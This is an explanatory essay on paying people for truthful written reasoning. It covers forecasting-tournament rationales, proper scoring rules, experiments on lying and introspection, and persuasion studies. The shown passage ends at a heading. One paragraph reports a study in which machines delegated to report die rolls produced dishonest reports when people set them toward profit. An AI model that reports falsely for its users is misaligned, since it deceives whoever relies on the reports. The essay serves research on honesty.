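# Paying people for truthful written reasoning: incentive designs and how they fail

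## What counts as truthful reasoning, and the basic tools for rewarding truth

Incentives for truthful written reasoning are payment rules meant to get people to state the considerations that actually led them to a judgement. Researchers, forecasting projects, courts and data-collection firms all pay for such statements in some form. A rationale is the written reasons a person gives for a judgement, forecast or choice. The payer can read a rationale but has no record of the writer's thinking to check it against. The designs that try to address this problem come mostly from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules make honesty worthwhile.

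Forecasting tournaments are a convenient example. Between 2010 and 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, asked thousands of forecasters hundreds of questions about world events. In a 2019 tournament, each forecaster gave a written rationale and a probability for every possible answer. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reproduces two of the rationales. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention, and another noted that the last known launch of such a missile had been in 2017.

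A hypothetical third forecaster, whom the organisers pay, reads the question, feels that nothing will happen, and enters a probability of 0.7 that there will be no launch. She didn't think about 2017 or Kim, but she now has a text box to fill.

If the forecaster wrote "I had a hunch," she would be telling the truth, but her rationale would look thin. Karvetski and colleagues found that the best forecasters more often consider opposing views and cite comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that give a rough frequency. Anyone who has taken the tournament's training knows what a good rationale looks like. In one experimental condition, forecasters expected to be judged on how closely their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on their accuracy, and comparison classes came first on that checklist. The forecaster finds the 2017 launch after a minute's search and writes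 it down. The fact is correct and the argument is respectable, but they aren't why she said 0.7.

### Three ways for a rationale to be false

A truthful rationale states the considerations that led the writer to their answer, without inventing any or leaving out a decisive one. The 2017 launch is an invented consideration because it did not influence the writer's number. Fact-checking would not catch this, since the missile launch did happen.

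A rationale can also mislead by omitting the main reason for a forecast. Suppose the organisers had let her see other people's forecasts, as they did in some conditions, and she chose her number because a teammate had forecast 0.7. She writes up two considerations that had a small influence on her and doesn't mention the teammate. Every sentence is true, but the reader gets the wrong idea of why she chose the number. A writer who knowingly invents or omits reasons in this way produces a dishonest justification, a rationale written to look good or to persuade.

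Rationalisation is a false account of one's own reasons that the writer sincerely believes. A week later, for example, the forecaster may remember having had 2017 in mind from the start. In *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) review how economists use written answers. They discuss rationalisation as a long-standing objection to asking people why they did something, and think it most relevant where some reasons look better than others. How much people can report about their own reasoning is an empirical question. The difference between rationalising and lying matters to a payer because incentives act on choices. Money can motivate a writer to stop inventing reasons only if she knows she is inventing them. If she believes her account, money may still make her think for longer before she writes.

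A truthful rationale can contain a bad argument. A forecaster who settled on 0.7 because he thinks July is too hot for missile launches, and who says so, has written a rationale of this kind. The 2017 rationale instead gives a sensible argument that wasn't the forecaster's reason. That is acceptable to a payer who only wants arguments to weigh, but not to one who wants to know how forecasters reach their numbers, and the text alone will rarely show which kind of rationale it is. Karvetski and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because earlier work had relied on forecasters ticking boxes afterwards to say which techniques they had used. They trained a classifier to detect comparison classes in the rationales themselves. This improves on box-ticking, but it still measures only what forecasters wrote, so the borrowed sentence about 2017 would score as well as a sincere one.

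### Why a reason is harder to pay for than a forecast

By 1 October 2019, anyone could check whether North Korea had launched the missile, and the payer could use the result to settle up with the forecaster. But nothing that happened on that day or later could show what she had been thinking in June, because either outcome was compatible with any account of her reasons.

Haaland and colleagues point out that open-ended answers lack a benchmark to check them against. A payer who cannot mark an answer right or wrong ends up rewarding something visible instead, such as length or polish. The researchers also warn that paying for more effortful answers might move those answers away from the reasoning that guided people's behaviour. They consider it an open question whether incentives can make open-ended answers more truthful at all.

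Economists and statisticians built the standard tools for rewarding truthful forecasts, which is easier than rewarding truthful rationales, and designs for rationales borrow their vocabulary. A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth earns at least as much, in expectation, as any other report. Such a rule is *strictly truthful* if every false report earns less in expectation, and *weakly truthful* if some false reports earn exactly as much as the truth. A flat fee of five dollars for any rationale is weakly truthful, but it gives no incentive to tell the truth because every text earns the same amount.

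When pay depends on what other people write, there can be more than one *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. For example, two forecasters might share a bonus if their rationales agree. If they had the same reasons and each expects the other to be honest, each does best by being honest. If each expects the other to cite 2017, each does best by citing 2017, whatever they really thought. Both patterns are equilibria. A proof that truth-telling is an equilibrium therefore shows only that honesty is best when the others are honest too. Some less honest equilibrium might pay just as well or better. This problem doesn't arise when a payment depends only on one person's report and a public event.

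### Scoring rules

Proper scoring rules do this for forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster for the probability she reports, and she maximises her expected pay by reporting her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the true belief maximises expected pay. Two such rules are very common. In both, p is the reported probability that there will be no launch.

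- The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which IARPA used for questions like this one, charges a loss of (1 − p)² if there is no launch and p² if there is one.
- The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, charges −ln p if there is no launch and −ln(1 − p) if there is one.

Some sources reverse the signs of these scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature treats a score as either a reward to maximise or a loss to minimise, and that most recent work uses the loss. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards, and their quadratic score adds up the errors on both outcomes, which doubles the figures below without changing which report is best.

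Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 probability and is scored by quadratic loss. If she reports 0.7, her loss is 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to seem decisive, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected loss by 0.04. In general, if she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from uncertainty she can do nothing about, and the second is the added loss from misreporting, which is zero only when p = q.

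The table compares these two rules with two other payments that a payer might think of first. The linear payment equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The zero-one payment pays her 1 if the outcome she called more likely occurs, and 1/2 if she called both outcomes equally likely.

| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Expected quadratic loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected linear payment | Expected zero-one payment |
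|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear payment is a mistake because the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The zero-one payment is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, so it is only weakly truthful. It gives her no incentive to pretend she expects a launch, but it pays the same whether she reports a probability of 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0 that there will be no launch.

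They also prove that proper rules come from convex functions. For any convex function G of the probability, meaning one whose curve bends upwards, the rule pays a forecaster who reports p an amount G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not, where G′ is the slope of G. If her true belief is q, her expected pay is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. That line never rises above the curve, so her expected pay is at most G(q), which she gets by reporting q. Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the quadratic rule. If the curve has straight stretches, several reports tie for the highest expected pay, and the rule is only weakly truthful.

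This assumes that the forecaster understands the rule and cares about her expected pay, and real participants do not always understand it. Even when the rule works perfectly, it gives her no incentive to explain her forecast honestly. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she has a strict incentive to report 0.7, whether she got it from a hunch, a base rate or a teammate. If the organisers pay only for the number, the scheme is strictly truthful about the number and weakly truthful about the reasons. She earns the same whatever reasons she gives, so whether she gives her real ones depends on whether she minds lying.

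### How much people lie when nobody can check

Economic theory has usually assumed that people lie whenever it raises their profit. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) calls this assumption the backbone of mechanism design and disputes it. Much of the evidence on lying comes from a simple experiment in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives more money for a higher number. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but if far more than one in six people in a group report a six, some of them lied.

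Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this type, with 429 treatments and 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They put reports of dice rolls, coin flips and draws from urns on one scale, where −1 is the lowest-paying report, 0 is a report worth the average honest payoff, and +1 is the highest-paying report. If everyone had made the highest-paying report, the average would have been 1. The actual average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a game with a top prize of one dollar, where honest players would average about 50 cents, this corresponds to an average payoff of about 62 cents.

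Larger sums barely changed what people reported. The most that a participant could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars across the studies, and an extra dollar moved the average report by 0.005 or less. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports the same result in a broader online sample from the United Kingdom. Many of the lies were also partial. In games with six outcomes, people claimed the second-best result more often than expected by chance, which suggests that they cared about not looking like liars as well as about money.

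The exact figure deserves less trust than the pattern. A second meta-analysis, *The truth about lies* (2019), found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonesty. It also found that liars lie to a considerably greater degree in die-roll tasks than in tasks where people report how many puzzles they solved. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, argue that averages of this kind combine results that are not comparable, even among studies that all use a coin flip. They are criticizing the second meta-analysis, but the 0.234 also combines results from coins, dice and urns. Abeler and colleagues put little weight on the precise value, but they do insist that it is far from 1, and the objections don't overturn that.

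### The private cost of lying

The natural explanation is that liars feel a loss, over and above any fine, which can be expressed as the sum of money that would just make up for it. To find out what this loss consists of, Abeler and colleagues formally modelled a wide range of possible motives and ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to rule models out. When they raised the true share of winning draws from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who falsely claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because such a claim had become less suspicious. Over-reporting fell when the experimenters could see the true draw, though not whose it was. Shifting people's beliefs about how others reported made no significant difference. The results ruled out all but two closely related models, both of which combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

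In the simpler version, a person's satisfaction is the payment, minus a fixed amount c if the report is false, minus θ times the share of liars among everyone who makes the same report. The weight θ varies from person to person. With payments of 1 to 6, c = 3 and θ spread evenly between 0 and 12, the model comes close to the pooled die-roll data. In its equilibrium, about 37 per cent of those who report a six are lying, as are about 15 per cent of those who report a five. For someone who rolled a one, claiming a six brings 5 more in payment, less 3 for the lie and 0.37θ for the suspicion. Claiming a five brings 4 more, less 3 and 0.15θ. So people who rolled a one claim a six if their θ is below roughly 4.5 and a five if it is between about 4.5 and 6.7, while the remaining 44 per cent or so report the one truthfully.

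The same arithmetic applies to the forecaster. Let B be what she gains by submitting the 2017 story instead of the hunch, and let k be how much she dislikes lying, measured in the same units. She writes the truth if k exceeds B. Under a flat fee, B is close to zero, so even a faint dislike of lying is enough, unless she hopes that a professional-looking answer will get her hired again. If the payer gives a bonus for impressive rationales, B grows, and only writers whose k is larger than the bonus stay honest. A strictly truthful rule would make B negative, so she would write the truth even if k were zero.

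k may be smaller for rationales than for dice. Part of the cost in the model is suspicion, and a sentence about the last launch attracts little because a careful and honest forecaster would write it anyway. The experiments also made people state a single number. Abeler and colleagues point out that this rules out lying by omission or vagueness and leaves participants little doubt about whether they lied. A text box leaves more room for omission, vagueness and doubt.

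*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that room can matter. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported ten die rolls themselves, for a few cents each. Others had a machine report for them. About 75 per cent asked for honest reports when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, but only about 15 per cent did when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. The stakes were the same throughout, but the dial let people get a false report without explicitly asking for one. A writer who leaves out the teammate's forecast is in a somewhat similar position, though nobody in these experiments wrote a rationale.

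How well a scheme works also depends on who joins it. Abeler and colleagues excluded experiments that people could choose to enter after learning the rules, and they caution that a scheme relying on voluntary honesty has to withstand participants who join because they are willing to lie. A forecasting platform that advertises high pay for good stories has no protection against this self-selection.

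## How much people can report about their own reasoning

Even if a payment rule stops the forecaster from lying, her rationale can still be wrong, because she may not know why she chose 0.7. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know their own reasons.

### The case against introspection

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone said it had not mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

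Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, using theories that everyone around them shares, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Someone explaining why they preferred a stocking might therefore cite its weave rather than its place on a table, because the weave sounds like a more plausible reason.

If that is right, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's judgement as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each fact had affected their ratings, and outsiders who had never seen the file guessed. In the table,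 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers accurately reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but the outsiders did just as well (0.98). The readers' reports about the other three ratings were nearly useless.

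This is a problem for any payer who has someone judge whether rationales sound plausible. The judge applies the same shared theories about why people act that may have produced the rationale, and so accepts a sincere but false reason and mistakes a true but odd one, such as "it was on the right", for a joke.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. But they expected people to report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. Stockbrokers, for instance, can say with some accuracy what they weigh in assessing a share, which Nisbett and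 Wilson attributed to training. A forecaster trained to use comparison classes might likewise report using them because she knows that forecasters do, and her report would be correct whenever she had followed her training.

### Choice blindness

The stockings experiment shows a bias across a group, but it can't show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that can. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

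Participants noticed at the time that the faces had been switched in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Many of the others explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

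Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between those and the ordinary ones. Their average lengths were also similar, at 38 and 33 characters. A bonus for detailed or confident rationales would therefore have rewarded both kinds equally.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards suggested participants had really missed the switch, rather than noticed it and been afraid to mention something odd. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, notes that many people miss such switches even when experimenters allow for attention, engagement and social pressure.

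The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason they didn't have when they made the choice, without noticing, but it doesn't measure how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. The participants were holding false evidence about what they had chosen, which seldom happens to someone explaining a forecast. Some of them also described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so their explanations still contained traces of the real reason.

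### When people can report their thoughts

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong questions. On their account, people can report what they have paid attention to, and do it best while it is still in short-term memory, which holds about four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report that she reached 315 along the way, because she had to hold that number in mind. She can't report how she knew that 3 plus 4 is 7, because the answer just came to mind. Practice makes more steps automatic in this way, so people can no longer report them.

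A good report is one that the person can give from memory, but Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the questions in the earlier research did not require people to remember anything. One experimenter asked participants why they had accepted more electric shock than average. The participants had never compared themselves with the average, so they had no answer to remember and could only theorise.

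Ericsson and Simon also blamed long delays between the task and the question. This is less convincing, because the interviewers in the shop asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice. A better explanation, which also fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, is that the shoppers never paid attention to position and so had nothing to recall. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. The two sides differ mainly over how often people use that knowledge when asked for their reasons.

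Asking people to talk while they work might change how they think. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, each comparing people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. *Thinking aloud*, which means voicing thoughts as they come without explaining them, had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who described or explained their thoughts performed better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

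The result removes one objection to thinking aloud, but it concerns how well people did the task, not how fully they reported their thoughts. A person could perform as well as in silence and still leave out the thought that decided their answer. Ericsson and Simon themselves quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

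### Better evidence on ordinary choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, checked people's reports against their behaviour. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table of nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given each feature.

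The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a second study, which gave each participant a new set of homes, and 0.57 in a third, about films. Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which makes a perfect correlation easy to achieve, but the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

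People knew less about how they had combined the features. The researchers described three common shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every feature that matters, and asked participants which they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got the whole combination right, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also tested outsiders, showing new participants another person's choices and paying them for working out how that person had decided. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus, yet their reported weights were more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-reports contain only shared theories.

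The conflict with the 1977 results may arise partly because Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects. Suppose that spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so. Both reports would be accurate, but they would cancel out in the average. Morris and colleagues compared each person's report with that person's own choices, so they could detect this kind of self-knowledge.

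Morris and colleagues' task also favoured accurate reports. They had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they acknowledge that few real choices come in tables with every feature labelled. In a thesis on food choice with 471 people and nine attributes, Farber (2026) found much lower accuracy. Only 12.9 per cent named as most important the attribute that their choices implied, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random guessing. But Farber had only 27 choices per person, and Morris and colleagues' simulations had indicated that they needed about 100 to measure individual weights well, so some of the mismatch may be measurement error.

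A payer can't easily select writers with good insight into their own reasoning. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures reliably predicted it, including questionnaires on how insightful people thought they were.

### What to ask, and when

A payer should ask for things the writer could remember, and ask early. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who reported during a decision said more, and revealed more of the intermediate steps, than people who reported afterwards. The later reports contained more statements about the final choice. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what really influenced them and rely instead on general theories about what causes behaviour.

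Haaland and colleagues give similar advice in their review of open-ended survey questions. To limit rationalisation, they suggest putting the text box on the same screen as the decision, possibly before the participant decides. They prefer an open box to a list of options partly because a list can suggest reasons the participant never had. But they warn that the box may make people deliberate longer and so change their decision.

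Fox and colleagues' finding on explanations supports the same conclusion. The organizers of a forecasting tournament may welcome a text box that makes forecasters think harder. A researcher who wants to know how people forecast without the box should hide it from a random subset and see whether their forecasts differ from everyone else's.

The payer should ask how the forecaster reached her answer before asking why. The first question might be, "What went through your mind, in order, between reading the question and entering 0.7?" She can answer truthfully that she read it, felt that nothing would happen and typed a number. "Why 0.7?" should come second because it invites her to argue for the number, and the payer should treat her answer as partly inference. The first question has to be about this one forecast, because "How do you make forecasts?" would probably produce a summary of the training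 manual.

Leading questions are even worse. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person can answer yes to "Did you use X?" without remembering anything, so an unprompted mention of X is much better evidence. The tick-boxes in earlier forecasting research have the same weakness.

Payers should accept "I don't know" as an answer and pay for it. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy in an experiment who had learned to tell from patterns whether he was about to win a game. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. The experimenters pressed him, and he gave a wrong description. A scheme that pays five dollars for a rationale and nothing for "I don't know" puts the same pressure on every writer, and those with nothing to report can earn the five dollars only by inventing something.

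Paying equally for both answers removes that temptation, but it also tempts people to answer "I don't know" because it takes two seconds to type. One compromise is to require writers to report what went through their minds and accept "I don't know" only when they are asked why. This suggestion is an inference from cases like the boy's and needs a trial with real payments.

Haaland and colleagues also collect advice on getting people to write more. They suggest asking few open questions, placing them early, providing a large enough box and saying roughly how long to spend. Telling respondents that the question is important and that they should take their time produces longer and more elaborate answers. A forecaster with more to tell will then write more, but one who acted on a hunch may feel that she has to produce more reasons. A suggested time of a minute or two seems safer than a minimum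 word count, which she could meet only by padding.

Forecasters could also explain their reasoning aloud. Haaland and colleagues note that recordings capture richer data than text, including signs of emotion. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment on creativity in which people gave different answers in writing than aloud, apparently because writing led them to evaluate and censor their ideas. A recording may therefore capture a forecaster's hunch before they edit it. But participants in the choice blindness research gave their false explanations aloud, within moments of choosing, so spoken reports also call for caution.

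Haaland and colleagues think people can often state essential parts of their reasoning, citing Morris and colleagues among others, but they caution against treating what people write as a direct view of how they decided. They add that even a rationalisation is informative about how people interpret their own behaviour. That information is useful to someone studying people's beliefs about their decisions, but much less useful to someone paying for the actual reason.

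### Telling rationalisation from lying

No incentive can get writers to report an influence they never noticed or a step that practice has made automatic. Experienced forecasters may have the most trouble reporting their reasoning, since more of it has become routine. A larger bonus would make them search longer for an explanation, and they would probably produce a more plausible story. A bonus for convincing a judge could even lead them to believe that story.

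A payer can look at how people respond to money to find out whether false rationales come from lying or from rationalisation. Paying enough for honesty can get people to reveal a reason they are hiding, but not one they don't know.

To use this, the payer needs some questions where the real influence can be measured. Suppose organisers give forecasters 100 short questions and show a randomly chosen teammate's forecast beside each one. Because the choice is random, the organisers can estimate how far each forecaster follows teammates, much as Morris and colleagues estimated the weight on kitchen quality. Afterwards, everyone reports how much the teammates' forecasts influenced them. Half receive a flat fee, and half receive a bonus that grows as their report gets closer to the estimate.

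Suppose forecasters moved an average of 40 per cent of the way towards their teammate's forecast, but those paid a flat fee report moving only 10 per cent. If those offered the bonus report 35 per cent, and the people who moved most also report moving most, then much of the gap between 10 and 40 per cent was probably concealment. If those offered the bonus still report 10 per cent, they probably don't know how far they moved.

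A rise could also come from guessing. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Norman Maier asked participants to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. He gave some of them a useless hint and then a useful one, and they all credited the useless one. To detect guessing, the organisers could add a cue that they know has no effect, such as a decorative map beside the question. If the bonus makes forecasters claim that the map also influenced them, the organisers are paying for guesses.

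The bonus may also just make people think harder. In that case, their reports should improve as much for harmless influences, such as the length of the question, as for embarrassing ones, such as copying a teammate. If the bonus instead reduces concealment, reports should improve mainly for the embarrassing influences.

A test like this estimates how often a group of writers conceal and rationalise on questions that the payer designed for it. There is no such estimate for a single forecast about North Korea, so the payer would have to assume that the test's rate roughly applies there too.

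## Paying for reasons that convince a judge

The most common way to pay for a rationale is to have someone grade it and pay more for a higher grade. A forecasting platform might pay $1 for each point out of ten. This could reward truthful reasoning if invented reasoning usually looked worse. People who invent an analysis have to make up details that they would already know if they had done it carefully, and they may make mistakes.

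The scheme works badly for the forecaster who had a hunch. Suppose a grader would give 5 to her honest account and 8 to an invented analysis built around the 2017 launch. At $1 a point, she earns $3 more by inventing the analysis, so she will do it if avoiding the lie is worth less than $3 to her. At 25 cents a point, she gains only 75 cents, so more writers will stay honest, but they will also earn less for writing carefully.

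The payer could refuse to pay for any invented account that the grader catches. If the grader catches a share d of them, a forecaster who doesn't mind lying expects 8(1 − d) dollars from inventing and 5 dollars from telling the truth. She prefers the truth only if d is above 37.5 per cent. If the grader also wrongly rejects one honest account in ten, d has to be above about 44 per cent. A grader who has only the text will struggle to reach either figure, since false explanations can look just like real ones, as they did in the choice blindness experiment.

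### The multitask argument

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a bonus for one part of a job can lead people to do the job worse overall. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill pupils in what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Teachers have limited attention, and a bonus shifts it towards whatever the school can measure.

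A writer faces a similar choice between polishing her text, which a grader can score, and working out what really moved her, which nobody else can observe. If she doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of polish is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the payer of one more unit of polish, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of honest recall. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the writer's cost of effort, is the amount of recall she gives up for each extra unit of polish. Suppose polish is worth $1 a unit, recall is worth $3, and each unit of polish displaces 0.4 units of recall. The best bonus is then 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −$0.20 per unit, so the payer would ideally charge her for polish. But anyone can make a text worse without effort, so a charge would only produce deliberately bad writing. The payer therefore does best by offering no bonus for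 polish, even if the grader measures it perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays can be very disruptive. A bonus for speed would draw the builder's attention away from detail, which is hard to measure. A fixed fee avoids this, but the argument assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, such as a builder on a fixed fee who still takes some care.

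For rationales, the dislike of lying that Abeler and colleagues measured plays the role of the builder's willingness. A fixed fee doesn't make people more honest, but it avoids paying them to lie. The analogy is imperfect because someone who invents a rationale not only neglects a task but also fakes what the grader measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom briefly discuss this kind of manipulation and suggest weighing the effort it wastes against the real work that a bonus encourages. An invented rationale also misleads its readers, which is a reason to make the bonus even smaller.

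### Advisers who gain by persuading

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested what people do when their pay depends on a reader's beliefs. Pairs of online participants saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. The company had changed its chief executive once, at an unknown date. One participant, the investor, estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive, and a more accurate estimate gave him a better chance of a £3.75 bonus. The other, the adviser, sent him an account that gave a date for the change and the success rates before and after it. A third of the advisers gained if the investor's estimate was accurate, a third if it was high and a third if it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

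Only the current success rate affected anyone's pay. The date and the earlier success rate served to make the current rate believable, much as a rationale helps make a forecast believable.

In one of Barron and Fries's examples, an adviser can make the same claim look almost three times as plausible by changing the explanation she gives for it. The company failed in years 1, 4 and 9 and succeeded in the other seven. The account that fits these results best is that its success rate rose from 50 to 83 per cent after year 4. Suppose the adviser wants the investor to believe that the current rate is only 50 per cent. If she keeps the date of the change and alters only the current rate, the results are 23 per cent as likely under her account as under the best-fitting one. If she instead moves the change to after year 8 and raises the earlier rate to 75 per cent, they are 66 per cent as likely.

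Advisers did adjust their explanations in this way. Those who wanted a high estimate gave a higher current rate and a lower earlier rate than advisers who gained from accuracy, and those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse. The table shows how far this moved investors' estimates in the direction their advisers wanted, compared with investors whose advisers gained from accuracy.

| What the adviser knew | Shift when the adviser wanted a high estimate | Shift when the adviser wanted a low estimate |
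|---|---|---|
| The true rates and date | +5.1 points | −6.4 points |
| Only what the investor knew | +4.0 points | −5.6 points |

These shifts are modest on a 100-point scale, but they occurred even though the investors could see the results and knew that two in three advisers had a reason to mislead them.

In another version, each investor saw a human adviser's account beside the true one and had to choose the one with the more accurate current rate. Investors chose the human's account 49 per cent of the time, so the true account had no visible advantage. Not all of these advisers were trying to mislead, since some gained from accuracy. The result is partly due to chance, which affects a company's results and means that the true account rarely fits them best. An adviser who has seen the results can write an account that fits better.

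Barron and Fries told some investors exactly what their adviser stood to gain, but on average this warning brought their estimates no closer to the truth. About 30 per cent of the accounts from advisers with a reason to mislead were truthful, and investors could not easily pick them out. The warning helped more when the adviser was lying than when she was honest, which suggests that investors became suspicious of both. Having investors make their own estimate first didn't help either, nor did hiding the company's results from the adviser.

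The advisers in all three tests knew the truth. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered a further experiment on warnings with advisers who know no more than the investor. None of this work concerns people's accounts of their own thinking, where a writer has even more freedom. A grader reading a forecaster's story about June has nothing like the ten years of results that an investor can compare with an adviser's story.

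### Why words make slanting easier

A forecaster can also mislead a grader without writing anything that feels like a lie. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) told 500 online participants the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and asked them to report it to someone who had to guess that chance. Half of them could send either a number or a word such as "probable". When senders gained from an accurate guess, 14 per cent preferred words. When they gained from a high or a low guess, the share was 25 percentage points higher. In a second experiment, academic researchers described study results to government policymakers. The share preferring words was 13 per cent when the researchers gained from accuracy, and 29 points higher when they gained from making an effect look large.

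Senders who stood to gain from a slanted guess still mostly gave honest numbers. In the experiment with the box, 76 per cent of their numbers overshot the truth by no more than 3 points in the profitable direction. Senders who preferred words slanted their words more than their numbers. The gap between those who wanted a high guess and those who wanted a low one was 10.5 points wider in their words.

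Thaler and colleagues think people like words because words let them deny having lied. Someone who knows the chance is 57 per cent would be lying if she wrote "66 per cent", but she can write "probable" and leave the reader to imagine 66. The other half of the senders chose between a number and a ten-point range, and incentives to persuade made ranges more popular by 30 points. This suggests that people want vagueness, whether in words or in numbers. Vagueness also worked on readers, whose guesses were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Readers who knew the sender's incentives still did not correct for them enough.

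A vague rationale can mislead without being false. The forecaster can write "historical precedent pointed the same way" and feel that she has told the truth, because it did, even though she looked it up after entering her forecast. A payer can make it harder to be vague by asking a precise question, such as whether she found the 2017 launch before or after she entered 0.7, but she can still lie in her answer.

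### When writers persuade themselves

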